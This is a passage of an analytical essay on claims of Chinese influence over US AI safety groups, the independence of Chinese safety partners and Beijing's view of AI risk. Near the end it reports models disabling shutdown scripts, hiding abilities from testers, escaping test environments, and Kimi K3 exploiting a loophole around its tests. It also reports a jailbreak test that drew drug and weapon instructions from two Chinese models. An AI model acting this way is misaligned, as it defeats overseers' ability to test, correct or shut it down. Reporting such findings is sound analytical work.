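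Lyman connects AI safety to his argument through the two Chinese guests, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. He lists their appearances in Chinese state media, such as a 2022 China Daily article by Zeng and a February 2025 CGTN interview with Xue. CGTN presented Xue as arguing that American chip restrictions had backfired, and Lyman writes that Xue delivered "the same position" from a Senate platform two months later.

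This is wrong on both counts. The panel took place fourteen months after the interview, and nobody on it mentioned export controls. Lyman's connection between the panel and the rest of the report depends on Xue repeating the Singham network's argument about chips. Lyman also calls the panel "the culmination of an influence campaign" without showing that anyone from his three routes paid for it, organised it or suggested the speakers.

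He is more cautious elsewhere. He leaves it to prosecutors, the tax authorities and the intelligence agencies to find out whether the three routes are formally coordinated. He also concedes that Washington and Beijing may one day have to negotiate about safe AI, though he wants foreign influence kept out of the American debate until then.

The IDAIS meeting in Shanghai is a better place to look for Chinese money, because the split of its costs between SAIF and the Chinese co-hosts is not public. If the co-hosts paid for the hall and the hotel rooms, SAIF's event would have received a Chinese subsidy, of a kind that is common at international conferences. To show Chinese direction, a critic would also have to show that the co-hosts used their position to decide what the scientists discussed or signed, which Lyman does not try to do.

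On 29 June Lyman published a second part, also about data centres. It focuses on the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American party that he calls the political arm of the Singham network. The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, an interactive version of both reports, counts 21 party campaigns in 14 states and about $23.6 billion in stalled investment. The party does not disclose its funding. The Washington Free Beacon's *Notorious, China-Based American Mogul Is Running Shadowy Influence Campaign* documents the party's personal ties to Singham's groups. For example, a party co-founder hosts a podcast for BreakThrough News, whose studios are inside the People's Forum.

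So the party and the network are close. But we can't work out how many projects would have gone ahead without the party by counting every one that ran into trouble where it campaigned. Maine's legislature passed a statewide freeze, which the governor vetoed. In Virginia, a Washington Post poll found that support for new data centres had fallen from 69% in 2023 to 35% in April 2026. A small socialist party is unlikely to have caused a change on that scale.

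### How Congress used the report

On 4 June Republicans Brett Guthrie, John Joyce and Bob Latta, who lead the House Energy and Commerce Committee and two of its subcommittees, wrote to the FBI and the president's science and technology advisers. They asked how the administration was investigating foreign influence campaigns against American AI. Gizmodo (2026) reports that they cited "evidence that strongly suggests" such campaigns exist and requested a briefing by 18 June. Their evidence came from the Bitcoin Policy Institute and Power the Future, according to The Washington Times (2026).

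E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition* describes this evidence as funding relationships, overlapping messages and alleged ideological alignment between foreign-linked actors and some American advocacy groups. Only the funding bears directly on the charge that China directs these groups. Messages would be expected to overlap whenever an American group and a Chinese newspaper dislike the same thing, whatever their reasons.

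On 10 June, Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to the acting attorney general to ask for a full Justice Department investigation (Cotton, 2026). He named Singham as a funder and Sanders as the host of the Capitol panel. He referred to Xue only as "a professor from Tsinghua University", and called the university a crown jewel of military-civil fusion. He did not mention FLI, SAIF or any other AI safety organisation. His two footnotes cite Lyman's report and the 2023 New York Times investigation.

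The claim that China pays for the Singham network became stronger with each retelling, though nobody had produced new evidence. In a 2024 chargesheet, a document that sets out accusations for a court to test, Delhi police accused the Chinese government of being the network's "ultimate paymaster". The case was about NewsClick, an Indian news site in the network. Lyman reports this correctly at first, but in his conclusion he writes that the Indian payments "were judicially identified" as Chinese government money, and he cites no judge's ruling. Cotton then told the Justice Department that "various investigations have found" the Chinese government to be the paymaster.

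Six House Republicans sent the Justice Department another request on 21 July. The letter, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), names Singham and the Party for Socialism and Liberation. It again names no dialogue group, but its wording is broad enough to worry such groups. The six asked the department to examine whether any organisation engaged in "public advocacy related to AI infrastructure or export controls" should register under FARA. That description would cover an AI safety group that publishes a paper on chip exports, as well as a think tank that wants tighter controls, though FARA itself is much narrower.

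Lynch and Jacobs (2026), in *Husband of Code Pink founder being investigated under federal foreign agent*, reported for CBS News on 16 July that a grand jury in New York was examining Singham's affairs in a criminal investigation. Their unnamed sources said the inquiry began with possible FARA violations and grew to include possible tax offences, such as false statements on his non-profits' tax forms. A grand jury decides whether there is enough evidence to bring charges, so its involvement does not establish guilt. No charge appears to have followed by early October 2026.

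This investigation may have had nothing to do with the AI letters. Grassley (2025), a Republican senator, asked the Justice Department about CodePink and the People's Forum in April 2025, more than a year before Lyman's report. A list kept by ICNL, a non-profit that tracks laws affecting civil society, shows that a House committee questioned two more of Singham's groups in February 2026. The committee's complaint about BreakThrough News concerned pro-Beijing content and American street protests. If prosecutors prove that Singham acted for Beijing, that would raise serious questions about the groups he funds, but it would not implicate FLI or SAIF, which have other funders.

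### Fake accounts and their reach

On the day of Cotton's letter, OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the best evidence so far that people working for Chinese officials had interfered in the American debate about AI. The report describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI had banned.

The people behind the first cluster wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese and asked for short English comments blaming data centres for high electricity bills. They once asked for comic strips about an electricity grid operator's auctions, based on reporting by a real regional newspaper. They posed as Americans of various backgrounds and posted the material on X beside links to real news stories. OpenAI thinks they probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese company that worked for provincial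 governments. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, which makes the attribution more plausible.

OpenAI called the first campaign "Data Center Bandwagon" and found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity". The second campaign mostly attacked American tariffs and technological dominance, and had links to accounts that falsely claimed a leak of ChatGPT users' data. Most of its posts attracted little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI placed it in Category One of the Breakout Scale, meaning that it stayed on one platform and did not spread.

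OpenAI's low estimate of the campaign's reach is more believable because the company has a motive to exaggerate that reach. It needs data centres, so it would benefit from discrediting their opponents. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that OpenAI's announcement echoed what others in the industry were saying. The estimate still calls for caution because OpenAI can study only people who use its products. Chinese operators who generate their posts with Chinese models would be much harder for it to find. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reported another China-linked bot farm on X at the end of August, so the two clusters were probably not the whole effort.

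None of this implicates the dialogue groups. OpenAI does not report that the accounts wrote about losing control of AI, posed as safety researchers or contacted a safety organisation. The people running the accounts impersonated worried Americans, so they did not need real ones to cooperate.

The fake accounts also do not explain why so many communities object to data centres. Experts who spoke to WIRED doubted that China was funding the protests and thought that any foreign interference was probably adding to existing tensions (*China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers*). Ben Green, who teaches at the University of Michigan, told Fortune (2026) that doubters should go to a town hall meeting and listen to the residents.

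### Can a group serve Beijing without payment or knowledge?

*Beijing's Trojan Horse* (Amuse on X, 2026) directly attacks the AI safety group FLI. Its author, who wants federal law to override state AI laws, concedes that FLI is "not a Chinese-funded organization in any direct sense", but thinks this hardly matters. He defines an influence operation as deliberately building a set of American institutions whose work reliably helps China, "whether or not the people inside those institutions know" it, and calls this united front work.

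This argument starts from the true premise that a scientist who meets only carefully chosen people in Beijing may come home with a rosier view of Chinese intentions. If he later tells a reporter that nobody influenced him, he may sincerely believe it and be wrong. Bank records showing no Chinese payment would not rule out this kind of influence.

But the author's own definition requires someone to construct the operation deliberately. He names two "upstream" organisations. One is Energy Foundation China, a non-profit registered in San Francisco, with offices in Beijing and several former Chinese officials in senior posts. The author reports that it has given more than $330 million to American organisations, and that House committees opened an investigation in 2024. The grants he lists went to environmental groups and universities for work on topics such as clean energy and low-carbon cities.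 He reports no grant to an AI safety group.

The other organisation is FLI. The author needs to show who built or captured it for Beijing, but he doesn't identify anyone. He names Vitalik Buterin as its largest funder but doesn't link him to the Chinese state. The rest of his evidence consists of similarities and contacts. Besides the pause letter and Tegmark's appearance with Xue and Zeng, he cites FLI's doctoral fellowship in US–China AI governance and Tegmark's prediction that the two countries will write global AI standards together. He adds that CGTN has publicised FLI's criticism of American companies' safety standards.

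The author also quotes a Chinese vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, who warned against "reckless competition among countries" and wanted the United Nations to provide the framework for AI governance. The author regards this as almost word for word FLI's position. But Chinese and Western scientists had already used the phrase "reckless competition" in the first IDAIS statement, in October 2023, so if anyone borrowed it, Ding may have borrowed it from them. Dialogue groups invite influential Chinese academics in the hope that officials will pick up ideas this way, so the resemblance could equally show that the groups' work has had some effect in Beijing.

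Very little could disprove the author's theory as he presents it. He describes his shock when the executive committee of the Texas Republican Party voted to oppose data centre construction, and he takes the vote as proof that the foreign-built "architecture" operates in both parties. Most people would take it as a sign that opposition has roots outside the left and owes little to a foreign campaign. If opposition from the left, opposition from the right and a group's ignorance all confirm the theory, then no observation about a safety group can count against it.

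One way to test the theory is to check whether FLI's views changed after its Chinese contacts began. FLI published its pause letter in March 2023, seven months before Tegmark attended the first IDAIS meeting. That is fairly good evidence that the idea did not come from IDAIS, although Tegmark may have known Chinese scientists earlier. A critic could look for those earlier contacts and check whether FLI's statements changed after them.

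Another test is whether a group takes positions that would hurt Beijing's interests. A group that served those interests, knowingly or not, would be expected to avoid such positions. FLI's invitation to Steve Bannon and Tegmark's wish for a superintelligence ban that would bind Chinese as well as American laboratories both fit badly with the theory that FLI serves Beijing. A critic could reply that Beijing would sign such a ban and cheat, but that objection is about verification and would show at most that FLI is naive.

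A third approach is to trace an idea to its source. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley writes that he can always trace alarming claims about data centres to American sources, often clumsy newspaper reports that spread on social media. He admits that China has an interest in slowing American construction and that his conclusions are partly intuition. Someone could trace the main ideas of AI safety in the same way. If they came from a Chinese institute, the accusation of Chinese influence would be stronger than it is now.

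### The accusers' own interests

Some of the scepticism comes from people who take competition with China seriously. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, wrote on X that telling Americans who dislike AI that the Chinese Communist Party paid for their opinions is not "a winning political message". His point was that the accusation would fail to persuade the people it insulted, and he did not say in that remark that it was false.

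Semafor reported that China was "becoming a scapegoat for US data center backlash". The Washington Free Beacon cites that report as an example of media outlets playing down foreign interference. Both have a point, because a government can spread clumsy propaganda and still be a convenient scapegoat for a much larger domestic movement.

The scapegoat explanation is plausible partly because many of the accusers stand to gain if the accusation succeeds. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported in June that pro-AI groups were taking the accusation to Congress. Chuck Flint, whose Coalition for Affordability & Prosperity opposes regulation of data centres, asked the chairmen of the intelligence committees to investigate foreign interference. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official who founded a pro-AI advocacy group, also demanded attention from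 Congress. TechNet, a technology trade association, welcomed the House request for a briefing and spoke of adversaries going "to great lengths" to weaken American innovation.

According to Domino Theory, Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that Build American AI, the advocacy group that Nathan Leamer runs, pays social media influencers "to spread pro-AI messaging and stoke fears about China". Lorenz also reported that many viewers probably don't realise they are watching political messages from corporate interests. The report covers messages about China in general, so it does not show that Build American AI paid anyone to accuse a dialogue group.

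The campaign is still awkward for Lyman's side. He objects to a "secret paid-influencer program" at the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a progressive organisation that has received large sums from Wyss, and he wants the public to see who finances political campaigns. That principle is good and applies to industry money as much as to foreign money. But his proposed law would require disclosure only of foreign funding, so the American executives behind Build American AI could keep paying influencers without telling viewers.

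## How independent are the Chinese partners of their government?

Several critics of the Capitol panel treated Xue Lan and Zeng Yi as if they were the Chinese Communist Party. Both men work at state institutions and have advised the government on AI. Concordia AI, a private organisation in Beijing, also advises official bodies. So none of the main Chinese partners is independent in the way an American non-profit can be. But people can advise a government without taking orders from it, and some of the partners have given much starker warnings about AI than China's leaders have.

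### Who can pay for AI safety work in China?

American dialogue groups rely mostly on donations. A Chinese group would struggle to do the same, partly because of the law and partly because few donors give to this cause.

The Charity Law of 2016 requires Chinese charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. It does not obviously exclude AI safety, since the charitable purposes listed in China Daily's *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) include science and education. In an amending decision, the National People's Congress (2023) added a requirement, effective from September 2024, that charity work "adhere to the leadership of the Communist Party of China". The amended law also requires charities to report any cooperation with foreign organisations, according to CECC's *Civil Society* (2024), a chapter by a US congressional commission that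 monitors human rights in China.

Foreign money comes under the Overseas NGO Law, also passed in 2016, which the public security authorities enforce. To pay for activities in China legally, a foreign non-profit must either register an office there or work through a Chinese partner. If it chooses a partner, project money has to pass through the partner's bank account, as EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) explains.

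Nick Corvino, who used to live in Beijing, cites the researcher Shawn Shieh in an essay for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. Shieh found that many Chinese non-profits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home within a few years of the law. But Chinese charities received only about $21 billion in 2023, with the largest shares going to health and education, while American charities received $557 billion.

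Corvino concludes that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money". He estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250–600 million a year on AI safety. EconoTimes points out that nobody has published a comparable figure for independent Chinese groups, so his conclusion is an informed impression.

AI safety research in China is growing, mostly inside established institutions. Concordia counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Twenty of the 28 main research groups it identified were at universities.

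Independent Chinese safety groups can barely fund themselves, so they are unlikely to be secretly funding American ones. State-backed laboratories do have money, but they and the universities also offer most of the jobs, so a Chinese scientist who worries about AI will probably end up working for the state, whatever his opinion of the government.

### Xue Lan and Zeng Yi

Xue is a professor at Tsinghua, a public university. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. He also chaired an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology. In 2021 the committee published ethical norms for AI, including the principle that AI must always remain under human control. It is unclear whether he still chairs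 it. The study uses the past tense, but Sanders introduced him in April 2026 as chair of what seems to be the same committee.

Xue also has many contacts abroad. He is dean of Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme at Tsinghua in which about 80% of the students come from outside China. He and Andrew Yao helped write a 2024 article in the journal *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" over AI.

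The presidents of Chinese universities are generally Party officials, and Singer and colleagues write that research priorities stay in line with national goals. They add that academics are among the main people who bring new policy ideas to China's leaders. The state therefore has some hold over Xue through his position, which also gives him some chance of influencing it.

Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, and a member of the expert committee that Xue chaired. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which is roughly the city of Beijing's equivalent of a national AI safety institute. It appears to test Chinese models for safety. Zeng has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction, and he signed a 2023 statement that ranked this danger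 with pandemics and nuclear war.

Xue's and Zeng's appearances in state media, which Sam Lyman listed in his report, show that editors who answer to the state found their views acceptable, but not that anyone told them what to say. An academic who wants a large audience in China has few other outlets. Their statements are more useful evidence. The view of American chip restrictions that CGTN attributed to Xue serves Beijing's interests well. Zeng's warnings about extinction are harder to explain as official messages, because China's leaders have mostly worried about other things.

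### CnAISDA, a coalition without its own staff

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) started work in February 2025 with an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, presented CnAISDA as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes in other countries.

As of mid-2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no budget, staff or research teams of its own, whereas Britain's AI safety institute started with £50 million a year and over 100 staff. CnAISDA's listed phone number and address were at Tsinghua. It represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

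Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* sorts the founding members into three groups. Tsinghua, Peking University and Zeng's Institute of Automation are academic institutions. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute are state-backed laboratories. The others are government-affiliated think tanks, including the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry and also serves the defence industry. The United States has put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations.

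Fu wrote that CnAISDA had "government support". Singer and colleagues believe her but could not establish which department gave the support or how closely it supervises the association. They suggest the department may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency. An American who meets CnAISDA should therefore assume that the government approves of the meeting, but not that every speaker has official instructions.

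### Concordia AI and its own account

Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, began working on AI at Tsinghua about ten years ago and then moved to Britain. He advised OpenAI around 2019 on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. After returning to Beijing, he helped the Beijing Academy write ethical principles for AI. SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a profile from a Singapore AI conference, describes him as a former investment banker at J.P. Morgan.

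In *Chinese AI*, from the American podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tse called Concordia "an independent social enterprise". He said it sits on committees that write national standards and gives expert advice to government bodies. He also said it helps AI companies set up safety rules, organises international discussions, and explains Asian developments in AI safety to foreigners. When the host compared it to FAR.AI, the American research organisation, Tse agreed that the two had a lot in common, but said Concordia was also heavily involved in national policy and standards.

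By "independent", Tse presumably means that the government neither owns nor directs Concordia; he cannot mean that Concordia keeps its distance from the government. An outsider would need to see its accounts and contracts to check this, and it is unclear who pays for its work. Corvino describes China's independent safety organisations in general as thinly staffed or "financially opaque". "Social enterprise" usually means a business with a social aim, so Concordia may earn fees from clients and may not be a charity under the Charity Law. If its clients include the companies whose models it tests, it could face commercial as well as political pressure.

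Tse has ties to both Chinese official bodies and Western researchers. His profile at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Brian Tse*, lists him as an adviser to the World AI Conference in Shanghai and an expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology, an official body for scientists. He also sits on the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance, which the industry ministry guides. He is a policy affiliate of GovAI, which began at the University of Oxford and is now an American charity. This affiliation shows that Western researchers value his expertise, but not that GovAI funds or supervises Concordia.

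Concordia's closest known collaboration with a state-backed body is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework covers severe dangers from general-purpose AI and sets red lines, with "yellow lines" as early warnings. It draws on the laboratory's "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety and capability should improve together, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. Concordia's staff also contributed to a technical report that applied the framework to more than 20 models in seven areas of risk.

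The Shanghai laboratory builds its own AI models, so it has an interest in how strict such a framework is. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the official working group on AI safety standards, which Corvino considers arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China. Working with the laboratory gives Concordia a good chance of getting its ideas into Chinese standards and a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials.

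Concordia's Tse argued in *Op-Ed*, an extract from his 2025 article for *Time*, that China takes AI safety seriously and that the United States should do the same. He presented official activity favourably, citing a Politburo study session, the national emergency plan and the removal of more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules. But according to Singer and colleagues, the safety checks in China's rules for generative AI focus mainly on politically sensitive content, so the removals are weak evidence that officials fear a catastrophe. Either an official messenger or a sincere safety advocate trying to persuade Americans might have written the article.

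Concordia also tests AI models and publishes some of the results. In May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that protection against misuse was improving while protection against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia had earlier tested whether DeepSeek's models refuse dangerous questions about biology. Publicly testing one of China's most celebrated companies requires some independence from the industry, though it isn't the same as criticising the government.

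### Do the partners carry messages out or bring ideas in?

Critics in Washington see the partners as channels the Chinese state uses to send messages to foreigners. Singer and colleagues see them more as experts who brought foreign ideas about AI safety into Chinese policy. The table shows how each view could explain four facts from their study.

| Fact | If the partners carry state messages | If the partners bring in foreign ideas |
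|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA's website is only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development"; its Chinese name does the opposite. | Beijing shows foreigners a concern that matters less at home. | The experts use their leaders' language to win support for safety. |
| Yao told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. | Many foreigners were listening. | He wanted to persuade the Chinese audience. |
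| In June 2024 Chinese panellists responded warmly to remarks by Max Tegmark about a Chinese safety institute. CnAISDA appeared eight months later. | Beijing wanted a seat among the new institutes. | The experts turned a foreign idea into a Chinese institution. |
| Seventeen Chinese companies signed safety commitments after an international summit in Seoul had produced similar ones. | Such promises cost little and look good. | A Chinese industry group adapted a foreign model for use at home. |

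Both explanations can be true. Officials may support CnAISDA because they want China to be represented, while its founders use that support to press for stricter safety rules. This is roughly what Singer and colleagues think happened. They interviewed dozens of people and read hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Party documents, so their account deserves some weight. But any interviewees who helped build CnAISDA may have exaggerated their own influence, and one of the three authors, Oliver Guest, had already argued for track II dialogues with China.

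The order of events suggests that the experts did not simply take their views from the government. Chinese scientists had begun to worry about catastrophic AI risks by the late 2010s. The subject did not become a significant part of government policy until 2021, and the Party leadership gave its most prominent endorsement of AI safety in July 2024.

The content of the warnings also suggests that the Chinese partners have some independence. Chan (2026) wrote in *China is scared of AI* that the threat to human existence is not central to Chinese AI policy, and that officials worry more about deepfakes of leaders, political dissent and social unrest. Yao and Zeng are therefore not repeating their leaders' main concern when they talk about extinction. Chinese partners mention such dangers in Chinese as well as in English. The Chinese version of CnAISDA's launch document, for example, refers to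 catastrophic and existential risks.

The best example of a partner defending a Chinese interest is Fu's article announcing CnAISDA. Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who convened the IDAIS meetings, has warned that letting anyone download very powerful AI models could be catastrophic. In the article, Fu disagreed with him, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find. Many of the leading open models come from Chinese companies, so her argument suits China, although plenty of Western engineers agree with it.

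Even if the partners sincerely want stricter safety rules, they may not be able to get them adopted. A dialogue group's understanding with Xue or Zeng does not commit the Ministry of State Security. Lee (2026), writing for an American think tank concerned with technological competition, judged in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that China's specialists in extreme AI risks have far less authority than its security and industrial agencies.

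### Could Beijing suspect the same people?

Chinese officials also have reasons to distrust these contacts. ICNL's *China Philanthropy Law Report* (2025) describes a party-state that sees civil society as a possible threat to its control. The rules on foreign money reflect that fear. Corvino thinks Beijing would probably not allow large foreign donations for AI safety even if it fully accepted the dangers. He also reports a common claim that the Party considers talk of an AI catastrophe either Western paranoia or a plan to hold China back.

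An official who believed this might see Concordia as a channel for Western influence. Its founder has ties to GovAI and once advised OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads its international work, is also a research affiliate at Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. On a trip in October 2026, the two discussed with American researchers whether both countries could slow down the development of AI. An American could cite the same trip as evidence that Concordia works for Beijing. The trip alone would not prove that either side directs Concordia.

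This risk helps explain why Chinese partners stay close to official bodies, because a group with foreign ties but no allies in government would be easy to shut down. None of this shows that officials suspect Concordia, and its seats on national committees suggest that at least some of them trust it.

### What would show that the partners are independent?

Public disagreement with official policy would be the best evidence that a Chinese partner is independent, because someone who only passes on the government's messages has no reason to contradict them. Agreement is much weaker evidence, since an independent expert might also agree with the government because they share its view or are afraid to criticise it.

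A dispute in September 2026 gave the Chinese partners a chance to disagree with their government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. Lee reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

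Xiao Qian, the vice-dean of Xue's institute, also criticised Amodei's essay. In *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, a Financial Times report republished in Arabic, Olcott, Leahy and colleagues quote her as worried and disappointed because the essay seemed to leave less room for cooperation than Chinese safety experts had hoped. Amodei also wanted to preserve America's lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, so she had reason to dislike the essay without being told to. She expressed regret about lost cooperation rather than the ministry's scorn, but she did not contradict the ministry.

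The following month, a Concordia delegation briefed OpenAI's staff in San Francisco and held meetings in New York and Washington, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), which relied on reporting by Politico. Among other subjects, they discussed the possibility of an internationally coordinated slowdown. Ng said the Americans particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did. Concordia was still discussing an idea that the foreign ministry had just ridiculed, which fits poorly with the view that it only repeats the official line. But discussing a slowdown doesn't mean Concordia recommended one, and Beijing might find it useful to learn how Americans would respond.

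The partners have so far differed most clearly from their government over the statement against building superintelligence. Zeng says that he and Xue both backed it, while no Chinese leader has publicly adopted that position. A sceptic could answer that Beijing would welcome a campaign that mostly restrains American companies, which are ahead. One test would be whether Zeng and Xue also argue in Chinese, to Chinese officials and companies, that Chinese laboratories must stop.

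It would also help if Concordia published its main sources of income and said whether officials review its reports before publication. Researchers could compare the partners' statements over several years with changes in official policy. Partners who regularly changed their positions just after the government did would look like its messengers, but the case for independent influence would be much stronger if they kept to an unpopular view and officials later adopted it.

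## Do the groups misread what China's leaders want?

Senior Chinese officials now speak openly about the danger of losing control of AI, so the dialogue groups did not imagine this concern. But some of the groups' publications make official statements sound more like commitments than they are. The most careful version of the naivety charge comes from Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language. In late 2025 he replied to an opinion piece in *Nature* which argued that China was leading the world in AI governance and that other governments should join its new international AI organisation.

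### Colville's case

Colville cites what China's leaders have told their own officials. In a 2017 national plan for AI, the State Council named a stronger international position as the main benefit, ahead of security and economic growth. A year later Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI was a "strategic lever" in the global technology race. Colville thinks the same motive explains China's later diplomacy. Xi announced his initiative on global AI governance at a meeting about the Belt and Road, and Chinese officials have since set up AI cooperation schemes with other developing countries. Colville expects the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025, to promote Chinese products and rules in the same way.

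Colville also discusses economic growth. The State Council wants AI to reach 70% of China's society and economy within two years. He writes that provincial officials under pressure to meet national targets have often ignored safety, as they ignored environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s. He gives the recent example of a bicycle-sharing company that moved into self-driving cars in June 2025. Within months, one of its test cars had run over two pedestrians, although China already had several standards for such vehicles.

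Colville also describes tests in which the China Media Project used a simple trick to get past the safety rules of two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Both gave instructions for making illegal drugs and weapons. The trick had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, but OpenAI had since blocked it and closed the testers' accounts after a single attempt. DeepSeek's own technical papers show that such tricks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models. DeepSeek said an extra control system had solved the problem, but the testers had used its website, where that system was presumably running. Colville asks how a country that regulates AI so heavily can do worse at preventing such misuse than one that hardly regulates it.

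His most important example is open models, because making them safer would require Beijing to give something up. Chinese companies and industry associations have long known that criminals could misuse such models, he writes, but they have offered no concrete remedy. A remedy would probably make the models harder to obtain, and the state has promoted open source since its 2021 five-year plan. Chinese open models have spread widely. According to the Trivium China Podcast, roughly 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, were based on Chinese models.

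Colville accepts that some Chinese scientists may sincerely want cooperation. But their views don't bind the government, and people who work at state institutions can put only limited pressure on it. He warns foreigners not to let Chinese promises, "amplified by well-connected groups" such as Concordia AI, distract them from safety failures they can observe. He quotes an official commentary saying that China's 2025 AI safety framework would win international trust and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. Colville still wants China to take part in talks on AI safety, but he objects to letting it lead them.

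The Human Rights Foundation, a New York non-profit, adds that nobody in China can freely test the government's claims. In July 2026 it urged policymakers not to mistake the absence of visible opposition to AI in China for public consensus, because the state has silenced the journalists, lawyers and labour advocates who might object (HRF 2026). This makes it harder for dialogue groups to check whether a Chinese company has kept a safety promise. When an American AI company breaks one, reporters and former employees often expose it. Foreigners checking on a Chinese company have to rely much more on the company, the state or organisations that need the state's goodwill.

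### How good is the evidence?

Colville's tests are revealing but narrow. The testers tried one trick on two Chinese models, and he gives no success rate. They also tested whether people could misuse a model, whereas the scientists at the IDAIS meetings worry at least as much about systems that act against everyone's wishes. A government could fear such systems and still neglect misuse. But the Chinese state can make developers block material it dislikes, as its rules on politically sensitive content show. If officials had cared as much about weapons instructions, they could probably have made the companies block those better too. They may have done so since then, as Concordia AI found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving.

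Colville's remark about Concordia is less well supported, as he gives no example of Concordia misreporting anything. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, has also been frank about weak rules. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law to mention AI, the newsletter said that the revision created no new binding obligations for developers and was mainly a political signal.

Colville has a better example in the newsletter's treatment of a 2025 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen repeated a well-known slogan that technology should be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and AI Safety in China took this as a hint that he worried about losing control of AI. He may have, but the slogan is a general one and could just as well mean technology that foreigners cannot cut off or that the Party can supervise. Readers in Washington who see only the English summary could easily conclude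 that the minister shares the fears of Western safety researchers.

### Does Beijing fear losing control of AI?

There is now a good deal of evidence that at least part of the Chinese government worries about losing control of AI. Regulators first described the danger in a safety framework in September 2024, when they wrote that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote the newest edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), under the guidance of the internet regulator. The committee describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of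 a test environment into real systems. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, perhaps beyond what people can foresee or control.

China's leaders have started to talk about keeping AI under human control. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could end up "losing control" if governments were slow to regulate, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the state news agency, reports that Xi said in Shanghai in July that AI should "always remain under human control" and made the same point to President Trump in November. Brakel of the Future of Life Institute had far fewer such statements to draw on when he argued in 2024 that cautious voices in Beijing seemed to be prevailing.

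It is harder to work out exactly what Chinese officials fear. In September 2026 Chen wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. That is a fear of American hacking tools, and the natural response is to build better Chinese ones. "Human control" is also a convenient phrase in a one-party state, where the humans in control would answer to the Party. TC260 lists other countries' export controls among the security risks of AI, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. A Chinese official who brings up export controls at a safety meeting may therefore see them as part of the subject.

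Chinese developers may also feel the danger less because they are behind American ones. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the telecoms company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the risks American companies were debating, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up in order to "feel the risks", though he also spoke of balance. But some Chinese developers have already seen signs of these risks. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole to get around a testing environment in August 2026, and a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder warns that the behaviour of AI agents can be untrustworthy.

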